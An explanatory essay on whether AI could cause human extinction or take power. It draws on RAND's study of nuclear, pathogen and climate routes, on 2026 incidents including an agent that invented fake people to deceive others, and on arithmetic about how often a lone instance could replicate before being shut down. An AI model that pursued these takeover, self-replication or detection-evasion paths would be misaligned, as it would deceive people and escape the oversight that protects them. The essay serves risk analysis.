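In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked whether AI could kill everyone on Earth. The researchers considered three methods: starting a nuclear war, creating and releasing pathogens, and deliberately overheating the planet. They analysed scenarios and worked out what each method would physically require, although The Sociable calls the exercise a war game.

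Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American that the world's nuclear warheads, about 12,000 in all, are too few to kill everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. Gases that trap heat thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but only if someone produced enormous amounts of them without being stopped. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer regards pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, and thinks extinction is possible but extremely difficult to cause.

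RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how close a lone instance comes to having each.

| What the AI would need | A lone instance in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No incident has shown one |
| Control of key physical systems | Only where people have granted it or left it unprotected |
| The ability to deceive people and avoid detection | Partial: one agent invented several people, but a student and a software maintainer saw through them |
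| The ability to survive without people | None |

The last row is the hardest to change. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could run the mines, factories and power plants it depends on, and keep expanding, even if every human died. Today people make the chips, repair the machines and keep the electricity on, so an AI that killed them all would soon stop running.

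However, causing extinction is much harder than taking control. After a disease that killed 99.99% of people, the 800,000 survivors could not govern an AI that had planned for the aftermath. An AI might also rule without killing anybody, by controlling what people know, own and are able to do. People could then maintain its machines, so it wouldn't need to be self-sufficient, but it would need a great many of them to keep obeying. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against one instance causing sudden extinction, but weaker evidence against it slowly taking power.

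### How far ahead, and how many copies

Pessimists and optimists disagree mostly about how far one instance would outclass everything that could oppose it, and about whether it could copy itself widely before somebody stopped it.

| | Stopped before it spreads | Copies itself widely first |
|---|---|---|
| **About as capable as its rivals** | Ordinary security can contain it | It competes for resources from a tiny starting share |
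| **Far more capable than its rivals** | It has to win through people and systems that it already controls | Bostrom's argument applies |

Karnofsky's lone AI belongs in the top right-hand box. To grow from one instance to the 2.2 million that would match GPT-5's output in 2025, it would have to double about 21 times. If it doubled once a week, with a 5% chance each day of being discovered and shut down, it would succeed about once in 1,900 attempts. If it doubled once a day, at the same daily risk, it would succeed about a third of the time. Its real chances would be lower, because millions of copies are much easier to notice than one, and the later doublings would take up a large share of the world's AI chips.

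An instance inside an AI company has less to hide, since the company expects its data centres to be busy, which is why Cotra's scenario begins there. An instance of a new model is also furthest ahead of the outside world there, because the company runs the model before anyone else can.

The size of that lead can change abruptly, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The developer could use thousands of equally capable instances of the new model to look for a deviant one, but it could rely on them only if the deviance did not come from the weights they all share.
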